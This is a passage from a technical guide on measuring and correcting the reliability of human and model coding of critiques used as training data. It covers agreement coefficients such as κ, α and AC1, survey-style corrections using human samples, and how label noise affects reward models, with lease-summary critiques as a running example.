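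*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a more extreme result on a legal benchmark, where models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a vote could not identify which.

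These were multiple-choice exam questions, so the percentages may not carry over to coding feedback. The danger is greatest when the coder has to check a complaint against the source. If the coding model misreads the notice clause in the same way as the model that wrote the summary, it could discard the tenant's correct complaint as mistaken.

### Comparing the remedies

Each of the usual precautions works against some biases and leaves others alone.

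| Remedy | What it can catch or reduce | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Blind double coding: two coders work without seeing each other's codes | Slips and personal habits | Errors that both coders share |
| Rotated order of critiques and codes | Order effects, which no longer favour one model or code | Order effects on each single critique |
| Hidden test items with known codes | Inattention, leniency and drift | Errors of a kind the test items do not contain |
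| Random sample coded by people | A model's average error, even if every copy shares it | Errors in single critiques and in the human codes |

Coders should be blind to more than each other's work. Conry-Murray and colleagues describe masking, in which researchers hide information that might sway the coders. Someone coding the lease critique doesn't need to know which company's model wrote the summary or what rating the tenant gave.

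Double coding works best when the two coders are likely to make different mistakes, so a person paired with a model is usually a better check than two runs of the same model. Conry-Murray and colleagues also suggest having an expert set the standard. For leases, that could be a housing lawyer who codes a small set of critiques for the other coders to match.

Hidden test items need to be as hard as the real work. Hosking and colleagues' misplaced answers also served as an attention check, and annotators rated them below the other answer in the pair over 97% of the time. Crowdworkers in the same project still overlooked most factual errors in assertive answers. They were paying attention, but spotting an irrelevant answer is much easier than checking a fact. A better test item for lease critiques would report an error without using a word like "wrong". If the developer inserts the same items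 every month, they also reveal drift.

### Correcting a model's codes with a human sample

The last remedy in the table can correct a model's totals even if no one knows why the model makes errors. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) presents a version called design-based supervised learning.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 critiques of lease summaries, and a model codes 3,000 of them, or 30%, as reporting a factual error. The developer draws 200 critiques at random and asks trained people to code them without seeing the model's codes.

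| | People find a factual error | People find none |
|---|---|---|
| Model finds a factual error | 46 | 18 |
| Model finds none | 8 | 128 |

In this sample the model reported 18 errors that people did not find and missed 8 that they did. It therefore counted 10 too many in 200 critiques, or 5 percentage points. Subtracting this from the total gives

30% − 5% = 25%

The human codes alone would have given an estimate of 27% (54/200). By chance, the model had coded a slightly higher share of critiques as errors in the sample (32%) than overall (30%), and the correction adjusts for this. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for the human codes alone. Without the model, the developer would need roughly 310 human-coded critiques to get the same precision.

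The method does this by giving every critique a corrected code:

corrected code = model's code + (human code − model's code)/π

A code is 1 if the critique reports a factual error and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that a critique enters the human sample, here 200/10,000 = 0.02. Critiques outside the sample keep the language model's code. Inside the sample, each disagreement counts 50 times because it stands for 50 critiques. The total is 3,000 − 18 × 50 + 8 × 50 = 2,500, or 25% again. In the full method, a statistical model predicts the human code from the language model's code and other facts about the text. That prediction replaces the language model's code in the formula, and the correction works even if the prediction is poor.

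It does not work if the developer picks the 200 critiques by hand, because π is then unknown. But the sampling rate can vary. A developer could sample 10% of the critiques that mention a lawyer and 1% of the rest, as long as each disagreement counts 10 times in the first group and 100 times in the second.

Egami and colleagues tested the method on 17 datasets, with 100 human codes for each and Flan-UL2, an older Google model, as the coder. On texts about misinformation, the model agreed with the human codes 77.6% of the time, and its uncorrected estimate of each category's frequency was off by 9 points. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 0.6% of trials. With the correction, the average error fell to almost zero and the intervals contained the true value in 96.2% of trials. The typical error of a single corrected estimate was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 from the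 100 human codes alone. On toxic language, where the model was right only 56.6% of the time, the correction reduced the typical error only from 5.0 to 4.9 points.

Baumann and colleagues got less encouraging results. In their tests, this correction and a similar one greatly reduced the number of false differences but raised the rate of missed or reversed ones by up to 60 percentage points, compared with mixing human and model codes without correction. With 1,000 human codes, using those alone gave the lowest average rate of wrong conclusions, about 20%. The less the model's codes have in common with the human ones, the less a correction can help, so if the sample shows little in common, the developer may as well use only the human codes.

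Several software packages now make such corrections, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) compares them. Newer work covers audits that have no fixed size, since an ordinary margin of error is invalid if people check critiques until the result looks good enough. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers a method that stays valid no matter when the auditors stop, and that uses the model's judgements to choose which items they check.

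The main limitation for training is that these methods correct totals and averages rather than individual codes. If the model found an error in a critique and people found none, the corrected code is 1 − 50 = −49, which makes sense in a sum but is useless as a reward for one summary. The other 9,800 critiques keep whatever mistakes the model made. A developer who needs an accurate code for each critique can look for a pattern in the 26 disagreements. If most of the 8 missed errors are indirect complaints like the tenant's, the developer can add an example to the codebook or have people code such critiques.

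The correction also depends on the human codes being correct. If the people who coded the 200 critiques all took "It's clear and I'd use it" to mean that the tenant was satisfied, the corrected total will contain their mistake. If a confident summary persuaded tenants not to check the notice period, the complaints they would have made are missing from all 10,000 critiques, so a larger sample would not reveal them.

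## Measuring agreement between coders

In the example of 200 critiques coded by both a language model and people, the two made the same decision on 174, a percentage agreement of 87%. This figure may be less impressive than it sounds because, as Artstein and Poesio explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, coders also agree by chance, and the amount of chance agreement varies from one project to the next.

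The agreement expected by chance depends partly on the number of codes. Two coders who guess will agree on half of the critiques if there are two equally common codes, but on only a quarter if there are four. Chance agreement also depends on how common each code is. Suppose two coders look for warnings of danger, and each answers "yes" to a random 5% of critiques without reading any of them. Both will say "no" to 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the critiques and "yes" to another 0.25%, so they will agree on 90.5%. That is slightly more than two coders who read every critique and agreed on 90%.

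### Cohen's κ and Krippendorff's α

The usual remedy is to estimate how often the coders would agree by luck and measure how far they exceed it. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed the best-known version, κ (kappa), in 1960:

κ = (Po − Pe)/(1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator, Po − Pe, is how much agreement the coders achieved beyond chance, and the denominator, 1 − Pe, is the most they could have achieved. κ is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals chance, and negative when it is worse than chance.

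To find Pe, Cohen imagined coders who hand out codes at random but keep to their own usual proportions. In the 200 critiques, the model found a factual error in 64 (32%) and the people in 54 (27%). By chance, both would find an error in 0.32 × 0.27 = 8.6% of critiques and no error in 0.68 × 0.73 = 49.6%. Pe is therefore about 0.58, and

κ = (0.87 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.69

Krippendorff's α starts from disagreement instead:

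α = 1 − Do/De

Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. To find De, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, pools everybody's codes and asks how often two codes drawn from the pool would differ. The pool here has 400 codes, of which 118 are "factual error" and 282 are "none". Two random draws differ with probability 2 × 118 × 282/(400 × 399) ≈ 0.417. The model and the people differed on 13% of the critiques, so

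α = 1 − 0.13/0.417 ≈ 0.69

The coefficients match here because the model and the people used the code about equally often. They differ when one coder uses the code more often than the other. Suppose a strict coder finds a factual error in 50 of 100 critiques and a lenient one in 30. They agree on 25 critiques with an error and 45 without, so Po is 0.70. Cohen's method gives Pe = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.50 and κ = 0.40. Pooling the two coders' codes gives De ≈ 0.48 and α ≈ 0.38.

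κ comes out higher because Cohen's idea of chance already includes the coders' habits, which excuses some of their disagreement. α treats coders as interchangeable, so a difference in strictness counts fully against them. Artstein and Poesio recommend coefficients like α for testing a codebook. Outside the test, each critique usually goes to a single coder, and the result shouldn't depend on which one. They see κ as more useful for judging how far to trust the codes on which two particular coders agree. If a strict coder and a lenient one both find an error, that is more convincing than agreement between two strict ones.

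In practice the gap is usually small, and it shrinks as the number of coders grows. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, treats the two as equivalent when two coders have coded everything, which is not quite right, since the values above were 0.40 and 0.38. Cohen's κ works only for two coders. Researchers with larger groups often use Fleiss' κ, which, despite its name, pools the codes as α does.

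### The customary thresholds

Artstein and Poesio describe choosing an adequate level of agreement as "little more than a black art". Content analysts usually call codes reliable if α is at least 0.800 and draw only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.800. Artstein and Poesio trace these limits to Krippendorff's 1980 textbook, in which he worded the lower one very cautiously. By 2004, he considered even 0.800 a low standard. Medical researchers tend to be more lenient. On a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977, anything above 0.6 is at least "substantial".

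The κ of 0.69 between the model and the people would therefore count as substantial in medicine but support only tentative conclusions in content analysis. With 200 critiques, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.58 to 0.80, which includes values well below 0.667. James recommends always reporting such an interval. For α, researchers usually get one by bootstrapping, which means drawing thousands of random samples from the coded critiques and recomputing α on each. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) argues for α as the standard measure and describes software that does this bootstrapping.

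Content analysts chose these limits for drawing conclusions from texts, and training data may need different ones.

### Ordered scales and missing codes

When coders rate the severity of each complaint from 1 to 5, plain κ treats a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5. α can avoid this by replacing "same or different" with a distance between the two ratings. The interval distance is the square of the gap, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. This assumes that all steps on the scale are equally large, which is doubtful for severity. The ordinal distance does not assume this and depends on how many of the coders' ratings lie between the two. For two coders, weighted κ similarly weights each disagreement in proportion to the gap or its square.

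In Krippendorff's example, four coders give 12 items values from 1 to 5. α is 0.743 if the values are treated as names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as intervals. Only the last two meet the 0.800 threshold, so a developer should decide how to measure the distance between values, based on what the scale means, before calculating α.

The example is also missing some values, since the coders supplied only 41 of the possible 48. α uses every available pair of codes for an item and leaves out items that only one coder has coded, because they offer no comparison. This makes α suitable for projects like HelpSteer3, where three to five people worked on each task. Cohen's κ requires both coders to have coded every item, and Fleiss' κ requires the same number of codes for each item.

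### Several codes per critique

If coders can give a critique several codes, measuring agreement means comparing sets of codes. Suppose one coder gives the lease critique "praise", "factual error" and "omission", and another gives it the same codes except "praise". A measure that checks only whether the sets are identical would count this as complete disagreement, just as it would if the second coder had chosen only "other".

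The computational linguist Rebecca Passonneau proposed a distance called MASI that gives partial credit:

distance = 1 − (codes in both sets/codes in either set) × M

M is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but neither contains the other, and 0 if they have nothing in common. The two coders share two codes out of three, and one coder's set contains the other's, so the distance is 1 − (2/3 × 2/3) ≈ 0.56. A researcher can use this distance in α.

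*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied why annotators disagree about which answer is better. Three of the researchers coded the reasons for disagreement in 50 pairs of answers from each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and could give a pair several codes. κ, which counted only identical sets of codes as agreement, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. For the same codes, α with the MASI distance was 0.68 and 0.62. The MultiPref coding therefore appears to pass the lower threshold when judged by α but not when judged by κ.

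Neither figure shows which codes the coders disagreed on. To find out, a developer can treat each code as a separate yes-or-no decision and calculate agreement for each one.

### Disputed boundaries

All these measures require coders to have worked on the same units, which is unlikely if they divided the critiques themselves. Krippendorff (2014), in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, offers a version of α for this situation. It counts the stretches of text that only one coder marked and the shared stretches that received different codes, then compares the total with the total expected if the same units were placed at random in the text.

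In Krippendorff's example, two coders mark nine units between them, and α is 0.49. Ignoring the codes and comparing only where the units are raises α to just 0.52, so most of the disagreement is about boundaries, and better definitions of the codes would hardly reduce it.

Krippendorff also describes a related coefficient that compares only how much text received each code. In the earlier example, one coder took "It's clear and I'd use it" as one unit of praise and another took it as two. Both coders gave every word the same code, so this coefficient would show perfect agreement even though the rewards differ. A developer who counts units needs the version that keeps each unit whole.

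James lists several alternatives. One is γ (gamma), which finds the best match between two coders' units and then scores the units' positions and codes. Boundary edit distance compares only the boundaries, counting the insertions, deletions and small shifts needed to turn one coder's division into the other's.

### What happens when codes are merged

When agreement is too low, a common remedy is to merge the codes that coders confuse. Suppose two coders sort 100 critiques by their main complaint, and each uses every code 25 times:

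| Coder A \ Coder B | Factual error | Omission | Tone | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 20 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Omission | 5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Tone | 0 | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| Format | 0 | 0 | 10 | 15 |

The coders agree on 70 of the 100 critiques. By chance they would agree on 4 × 0.25² = 25% of them, so κ = (0.70 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.60, which is below both thresholds.

Mutual information measures how much one coder's decision reveals about the other's. Before any codes are seen, coder B's choice has four equally likely possibilities, or 2 bits of uncertainty. If coder A chose "factual error" or "omission", coder B chooses the same code 80% of the time and the other of the two 20% of the time, which leaves 0.72 bits. For "tone" and "format", the split is 60% to 40%, which leaves 0.97 bits. The average is about 0.85 bits, so the mutual information is 2 − 0.85 = 1.15 bits.

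Now the developer merges factual errors and omissions into "content", and tone and format into "presentation". The coders never confused a content problem with a presentation problem, so they now agree on all 100 critiques and κ rises to 1.00. But the two new codes are equally common, so the coders' labels can share at most 1 bit of information per critique.

Of the 1.15 bits, 1 bit came from distinguishing content from presentation, 0.14 bits from distinguishing factual errors from omissions, and 0.01 bits from distinguishing tone from format. Merging removed the last two parts. By the data-processing inequality, merging can never increase the total, because each merged code depends only on the original code. Merging can increase κ, however, because it turns some disagreements into agreements. κ rises whenever this outweighs the extra agreement expected by chance from having fewer codes.

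Whether κ rises, and how much information it costs, depends on which codes are merged:

| Codes after merging | κ | Shared information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error; omission; tone; format | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| Factual error; omission; presentation | 0.84 | 1.14 |
| Content; presentation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Factual error or tone; omission or format | 0.40 | 0.12 |

Merging only tone and format looks like the best choice. It raises κ above 0.800 and loses almost no information, because these coders could barely tell tone from format. Also merging factual errors with omissions gives a perfect κ but loses a distinction that the coders had made fairly well. Someone who saw only the κ column would prefer the perfect score, and a wrong notice period and a missing deposit could then no longer receive different rewards.

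The developer could also keep all four codes and count confusing two content codes, or two presentation codes, as half a disagreement. Weighted κ is then 0.76. This approach deletes nothing, but others may dispute the choice of one-half.

*Mutual Information as a Measure of Intercoder Agreement* proposes a coefficient based on shared information, which gave similar results to κ in a test of the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. That is reassuring, but the survey's codes stayed fixed, and the two measures are most likely to conflict when the codes change.

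Shared information can be high even when coders disagree. If one coder labeled every factual error "omission" and every omission "factual error", the other coder's codes would still be perfectly predictable from these, so shared information would be at its maximum. Chance patterns in a small sample also inflate the estimate, especially with many codes. It makes sense to report shared information alongside κ or α, not in place of them.

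Krippendorff has also studied how much one can learn about reliability from a set of test data. One can learn very little if nearly all the codes are the same, so he developed two measures of this to accompany α, much as statistical power accompanies a significance test. The online guide *Inter-Coder Agreement* gives an extreme example in which two coders agree on three of four cases but α is 0, because one of them never used the second category. Both figures depend on a single case, so the α of 0 is no better evidence about reliability than the 75% agreement.

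Merging codes removes variation, so it can raise agreement while losing information. If the developer merged all four codes into one, the coders would always agree, but their codes would share 0 bits of information. κ would be undefined (0/0), because nobody can test whether coders distinguish between codes when there is only one.

### One grade or the average of three

Agreement figures can also differ because one describes a single coder and another describes a group. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, report both. They needed human grades to test a method for evaluating rerankers, programs that order search results. They paid 46 annotators, each with a degree in the relevant subject, to judge how well documents answered a query, without telling them which program had picked which document. The annotators graded each document from 0 to 4 using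 four increasingly strict questions. They gave 7,080 grades to 2,268 documents, at least three per document.

For a single grade, α with the interval distance is 0.571, which is below 0.667. For the average grade of a panel, the reliability is 0.802, measured as an intraclass correlation, which is the expected correlation between the averages of two independent panels. The change of statistic explains almost none of the gap, because the intraclass correlation for a single grade is 0.572.

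The gap comes from averaging. Let T be the variance of the real differences between documents and E the variance of one annotator's errors. The reliability of a single grade is r = T/(T + E). Averaging the grades of k annotators with independent errors divides E by k, so the reliability becomes T/(T + E/k). Written in terms of r, this is the Spearman–Brown formula:

r_k = kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

For three annotators and r = 0.572,

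r₃ = 3 × 0.572/(1 + 2 × 0.572) ≈ 0.800

The published reliability of 0.802 is therefore consistent with a panel of three, since solving the formula for k gives 3.03. The average document received slightly more grades than that (7,080/2,268 ≈ 3.12), presumably because some documents appeared in more than one comparison. A panel of 3.12 would have a reliability of 0.807, which is close to the published figure.

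Which figure matters depends on whether the developer will use single ratings or averages. If coders rate the severity of the tenant's complaints, the lower figure applies when each rating goes into the reward by itself, and the higher one applies when three coders rate every complaint and the reward uses their average. With the same annotators, reaching 0.9 would take seven grades per document.

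The formula holds only if the annotators' errors are independent. Averaging does not remove a mistake that all the annotators share, and a second panel that makes the same mistake will agree with the first.

### Rare codes and the dispute over AC1

The strictest of the four questions was whether a document fully resolved the searcher's need with nothing important left to add. Excluding undecided answers, only 11.8% of the annotators' answers were "yes". For this question, Schmidt and colleagues report a Fleiss' κ of 0.411 and, from the same answers, a value of 0.846 for AC1, a coefficient by the statistician Kilem Gwet.

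Both also use the formula (Po − Pe)/(1 − Pe), and they differ only in the agreement they expect by chance. For a yes-or-no question where a share p of the answers is "yes", these are

Fleiss' κ: Pe = p² + (1 − p)² ≈ 0.792

AC1: Pe = 2p(1 − p) ≈ 0.208

Working backward from κ, the annotators must have agreed about 87.7% of the time. Putting this into the formula for AC1 gives

(0.877 − 0.208)/(1 − 0.208) ≈ 0.845

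which matches the published value apart from rounding. Fleiss' κ attributes most of the 87.7% to chance, and AC1 attributes little of it to chance.

In the same data, when one annotator said "no", another also said "no" about 93% of the time, but when one said "yes", another agreed only about 48% of the time. Artstein and Poesio prove that for a rare code, κ is approximately the agreement on that code. Here κ is 0.48 minus a correction of 0.07. κ therefore mainly measures agreement on "yes", while AC1 mostly reflects agreement on the far more common "no".

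Supporters of AC1 say that κ can be low even when coders are accurate. Suppose 2% of critiques warn of a danger and each coder independently makes the wrong decision on 2% of all critiques. The coders agree on 96% of the critiques, but κ is only 0.48, whereas AC1 is 0.96. Supporters also object that a Pe of 0.79 describes people who guess on every item, whereas real coders guess mainly on hard ones. *Do Not Force Agreement* (2016), a reply to Krippendorff in this dispute, argues that chance agreement depends on difficulty. Much of the agreement on an extremely hard task is luck because almost everyone has to guess, while agreement on an extremely easy task is real because almost everyone is right.

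Artstein and Poesio defend κ's low values. They argue that reliability means being able to tell codes apart, and that when one code is very common, coders can often agree and often be right without doing so. For example, the two coders who flagged a random 5% of critiques without reading them have a κ of 0, as they should, but an AC1 of about 0.90. Supporters of AC1 can answer that real coders do read the critiques and that a developer can check this with hidden test items, but a high AC1 alone does not show it.

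κ reflects a problem even with the coders who were right 98% of the time, because each of them flags about 4% of the critiques and half of those contain no warning. The κ of 0.48 is a fair description if every flag lowers a reward, since half of the penalties are then mistakes, but 0.96 is more accurate if the developer only wants to know whether a typical decision is correct. James notes that some recent studies with very unequal codes report AC1 alongside κ. Reporting agreement on "yes" and on "no" separately, such as the 48% and 93% above, would probably be more informative than either coefficient.

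### Comparing published figures

Annotators' agreement on which of two answers is better tends to look low compared with coders' agreement on codes. In a study by de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), *Tracing How Annotators Think*, people chose the more helpful of two chatbot answers, and their agreement was α = 0.25. If the two options were equally common, that α means two annotators agreed on roughly 62% of the pairs. Obi and colleagues reported an α of 0.85 for their codebook of human values.

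| Data | Task | Coders or annotators | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref (Zhang and colleagues) | Say which of two answers is better and by how much, or call a tie | Four per pair | Quadratic-weighted κ | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 (Zhang and colleagues) | Rate two answers from 1 to 5; the difference gives the preference | Three to five per pair | Quadratic-weighted κ | 0.389 |
| Reading-process study (de Langis and colleagues) | Choose the more helpful of two answers | Three per pair, from 300 people recruited online | α | 0.25 |
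| Value Imprint (Obi and colleagues) | Assign one of seven values to a text | Five researchers | α | 0.85 |

This table doesn't show that HelpSteer2's annotators were more careful than those in the reading-process study, because quadratic-weighted κ gives partial credit for near misses, which can't occur in a choice between two answers. The measure alone can change the score considerably, as Schmidt and colleagues' grades show. Two annotators were within one step of each other 77.8% of the time. For single grades, α was 0.571 and AC2, a version of AC1 that credits near misses, was 0.630.

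The studies also used different material, and agreement is higher on easy pairs than on close ones, whatever the annotators' skill. NVIDIA removed pairs with high disagreement from HelpSteer2 before releasing it, but Zhang and colleagues put them back to study disagreement. The same annotators would presumably have agreed more on the released version. De Langis and colleagues left out the longest texts and pairs in which both answers were trivially short.

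Experience may explain part of the gap between 0.25 and 0.85. Obi and colleagues had practised their codes together, whereas each participant in the reading-process study did a short tutorial and then judged ten pairs. The tasks also differed. The five researchers were applying the same definitions, so a disagreement meant that someone had misread a definition or that the definition was unclear. People choosing between answers may disagree because their tastes differ, without either being wrong, and much of the disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 is of this kind.

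To find out whether a new codebook is better than the old one, a developer can give each one to a similar group of coders who have seen neither, have both groups code the same random sample of critiques, and calculate the same measure of agreement for each group. If the new codebook has fewer codes, α may well rise for that reason alone, so the developer should also check whether the codes assigned by different coders share as much information as they did with the old codebook.

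## How reliable codes must be for training

A new codebook can improve agreement over the old one and still not be good enough for training. The κ of 0.69 for the 200 lease critiques is below content analysts' threshold of 0.8, but they set that threshold for codes used for a different purpose.

### Where the 0.8 comes from

In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) trace the 0.8 threshold for reliability to a remark on page 147 of Krippendorff's 1980 textbook. Content analysts at the time often coded two variables by hand and looked for a correlation between them. Krippendorff observed that these correlations "tend to be insignificant" when the codes' reliability is below 0.8.

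Random errors weaken correlations. A standard formula estimates the observed correlation by multiplying the true correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If both reliabilities are 0.8, a true correlation of 0.25 appears as 0.20, which is just large enough to be statistically significant in a sample of 100 texts. If both are 0.6, it appears as 0.15 and is not significant. The reliability threshold therefore helps researchers avoid missing a real relationship in a small sample.

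Developers who train a model, by contrast, code only one variable by hand. The model learns to predict it from the text, and with enough examples the random errors largely cancel out. Krippendorff's rule applies only if the disagreement is random, because a pattern in the coders' errors could make unrelated variables look correlated. Reidsma and Carletta argue that this condition matters even more in machine learning, because learning algorithms are designed to find patterns.

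### Random errors and an overused label

To test this, they needed data with known correct labels, so they simulated it. A program generated 3,000 items, each with one feature and one of five roughly equally common labels. The feature predicted the label weakly in some versions and very strongly in others. A simulated coder then made mistakes, producing 200 versions of the coded data with κ between 0 and 1. A neural network learned from 2,000 of the coded items and predicted the labels of the other 1,000. The researchers scored its predictions against the coder's labels, as a developer would have to, and also against the true ones.

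When the coder made random mistakes, the network could ignore them even at very low κ. It scored higher against the true labels than against the coder's, because in some of its apparent errors the network was right and the coder was wrong.

When the coder instead overused the rarest label, the network learned to overuse it too. Scoring against the coder's labels counted these shared mistakes as correct, so the network looked more accurate than it was.

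| Relationship between feature and label | κ below which measured accuracy was too high |
|---|---|
| Very strong | About 0.55 |
| Moderate or strong | Within the range researchers usually tolerate (0.67 to 0.8) |
| Weak | Sometimes above 0.8 |

Using α instead of κ, or changing the amount of data, made little difference. The simulation had only one feature, and real text probably offers more patterns for a model to copy. Suppose a coder assigns "factual error" to every critique that contains a number. That is right for the lease critique but wrong for "It took me 10 minutes to find the rent". A model that learns the same habit will do well on any test set this coder has prepared.

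### What happens to the reward

The same distinction applies to preferences. Let p be the share of critiques that really favour the longer of two summaries, and q the share that appear to after coding. If coders flip each preference with probability ε, regardless of its direction, then

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

With ε = 0.1, a true share of 0.70 appears as 0.66. The gap between the two Bradley–Terry scores shrinks from 0.85 to 0.66, but the longer summary still scores higher. The order stays the same as long as ε is below 0.5.

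Now suppose that coders misread a share s of the critiques favouring the shorter summary and make no mistakes on the others. Then

q = p + s(1 − p)

With s = 0.2, an even split appears as a 0.60 share for the longer summary. A true share of 0.45 appears as 0.56, so the longer summary wrongly ranks first. This happens whenever the true share is between 0.375 and 0.5. Increasing the number of critiques from 100 to 10,000 shrinks the margin of error around 0.56 from about 0.10 to 0.01, but this makes the developer more certain of the wrong answer.

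Agreement may not reveal the difference. If two coders make their errors independently and the true share is 0.45, the results are:

| Type of error | Share recorded for the longer summary | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of all preferences flipped | 0.46 | 82% | 0.64 |
| 20% of preferences for the shorter summary misread | 0.56 | 82% | 0.64 |

If both coders misread the same critiques, κ rises to 1 but the reversal remains. When tested on these codes, a reward model that always chooses the longer summary would seem to be right 56% of the time, although it is actually right 45% of the time.

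A developer who knows the flip rate can correct for random errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of direct preference optimisation that does this by changing the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss with the recorded label − ε × loss with the label reversed]/(1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.5 the labels are pure noise and the denominator is zero. The equivalent correction for a share is p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which turns 0.66 back into 0.70. But it assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions. If the developer applies it with ε = 0.1 to the misread critiques, 0.56 becomes 0.575, further from the true 0.45.

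Errors can lean in one direction even when the codebook is unbiased. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many annotators' preferences in the same direction. They show mathematically that averaging can fail to remove such a shift even if each annotator's state varies independently, but they offer no data on whether the shift occurs.

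Some systematic errors do little harm. An error that raises the scores of both answers equally cancels out in the Bradley–Terry formula. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found in experiments that systematic shifts in graded preferences barely affected the resulting reward models.

### Training on deliberately corrupted labels

In the same experiments, the reward model tolerated random errors in its training labels, as measured by RewardBench, a standard test on which guessing gets about 50%. It scored 80.4% with a quarter of the labels replaced by random ones, 75.7% with half replaced and 72.2% with three quarters replaced.

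In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained two reward models of different sizes. Swapping 10% reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between the two answers' scores halved with 16% of labels swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. A smaller gap is harmless if the order is still right, as the first formula shows. Wu also had the reward models choose the best of up to 64 answers, and judged the choices with a reward model trained on the original labels. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the chosen answers improved on random ones. The corrupted models' own scores still kept rising, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen no problem.

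Noise also raised the scores' correlation with length, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half the labels were swapped. Random errors can therefore leave a reward model biased, presumably because a weaker signal from the labels gives the model's existing tendencies more influence.

Real errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts typically lead to more disagreement. Wu swapped 30% of the labels in two ways. Swapping the pairs with the largest score gaps left the signal largely intact, while swapping those with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. This is surprising, since a wrong label on a clear case might seem more misleading. The result suggests that the overall error rate is a poor guide to the damage, and that developers should check close cases separately.

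### Looking for patterns in the disagreements

Reidsma and Carletta propose a test that does not require knowing the correct labels. They look only at the items on which two coders disagree and check whether one coder's label predicts the other's. If it does, the disagreement has a pattern that a model could learn.

In the earlier example with four codes, the coders disagreed on 30 of 100 critiques. In each disagreement, either one chose "tone" and the other "format", or one chose "factual error" and the other "omission". The test would detect this pattern. Confusing tone with format affects the reward only if the two codes have different weights.

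The test has several limits:

- A clean result proves little, because there may be too few double-coded items to reveal a pattern. Reidsma and Carletta acknowledge this.
- Even random disagreement creates a weak relationship, because if one coder chose "tone" and they disagree, the other cannot have chosen "tone". The developer needs a version of the test that allows for this, which statisticians call a test of quasi-independence.
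- With a yes-or-no code, one coder's answer on a disputed item is always the opposite of the other's, so the test is useless. The developer can compare the two directions instead. In the sample of 200 lease critiques, the model alone found a factual error 18 times and the people alone found one 8 times. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time.
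- Errors that both coders make never appear among the disagreements.

In complicated cases, Reidsma and Carletta recommend simulating the kind and amount of error the developer suspects and measuring its effect on the trained model.

### Models that exceed their annotators' agreement

A model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other, although researchers often treat agreement between annotators as the highest score a model can reach. Suppose that coders, faced with an ambiguous remark, choose "omission" 70% of the time and "factual error" 30% of the time. Two coders will agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of such remarks, while a model that always chooses "omission" will agree with each coder 70% of the time.

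Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) confirmed this with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Two noisy annotators labelled 1,000 training items between them, and both labelled the same 100 test items. κ averaged 0.16 between the annotators and about 0.35 between the trained model and each annotator.

The researchers then varied how noisy the annotators were, how much their standards differed, and how much information the model lacked. When the model always gave its most likely answer, it beat the annotators' agreement in 26 of 27 settings. It did so even when one annotator was stricter than the other, because it learned a standard between the two. It lost when the annotators were consistent, shared the same standard and relied heavily on information the model did not have. Coders who can open the lease would have such information, while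 a model that sees only the critique would not.

### Do coders repeat their own codes?

Two coders may disagree because they read critiques differently, or because each would give a different answer on another day. A developer can tell these apart by measuring stability, which is how often a coder gives the same critique the same code when coding it again.

Researchers rarely do this. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, found only 56 publications reporting it among more than 80,000 in computational linguistics. They propose combining stability with agreement between annotators:

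| | Annotators disagree with one another | Annotators agree with one another |
|---|---|---|
| They repeat their own labels | A subjective item on which people hold different views | A straightforward item |
| They change their own labels | An ambiguous or difficult item, or careless work | A systematic error, or a general change in values |

In their experiment, 16 crowdworkers labelled 200 texts twice, two weeks apart. The tasks ranged from spotting offensive language to deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators repeated their own labels 74.2% of the time and agreed with one another 66.7% of the time, so much of what looks like a difference of opinion may be inconsistency. However, the researchers had picked texts with high disagreement, and both figures would probably be higher for ordinary texts.

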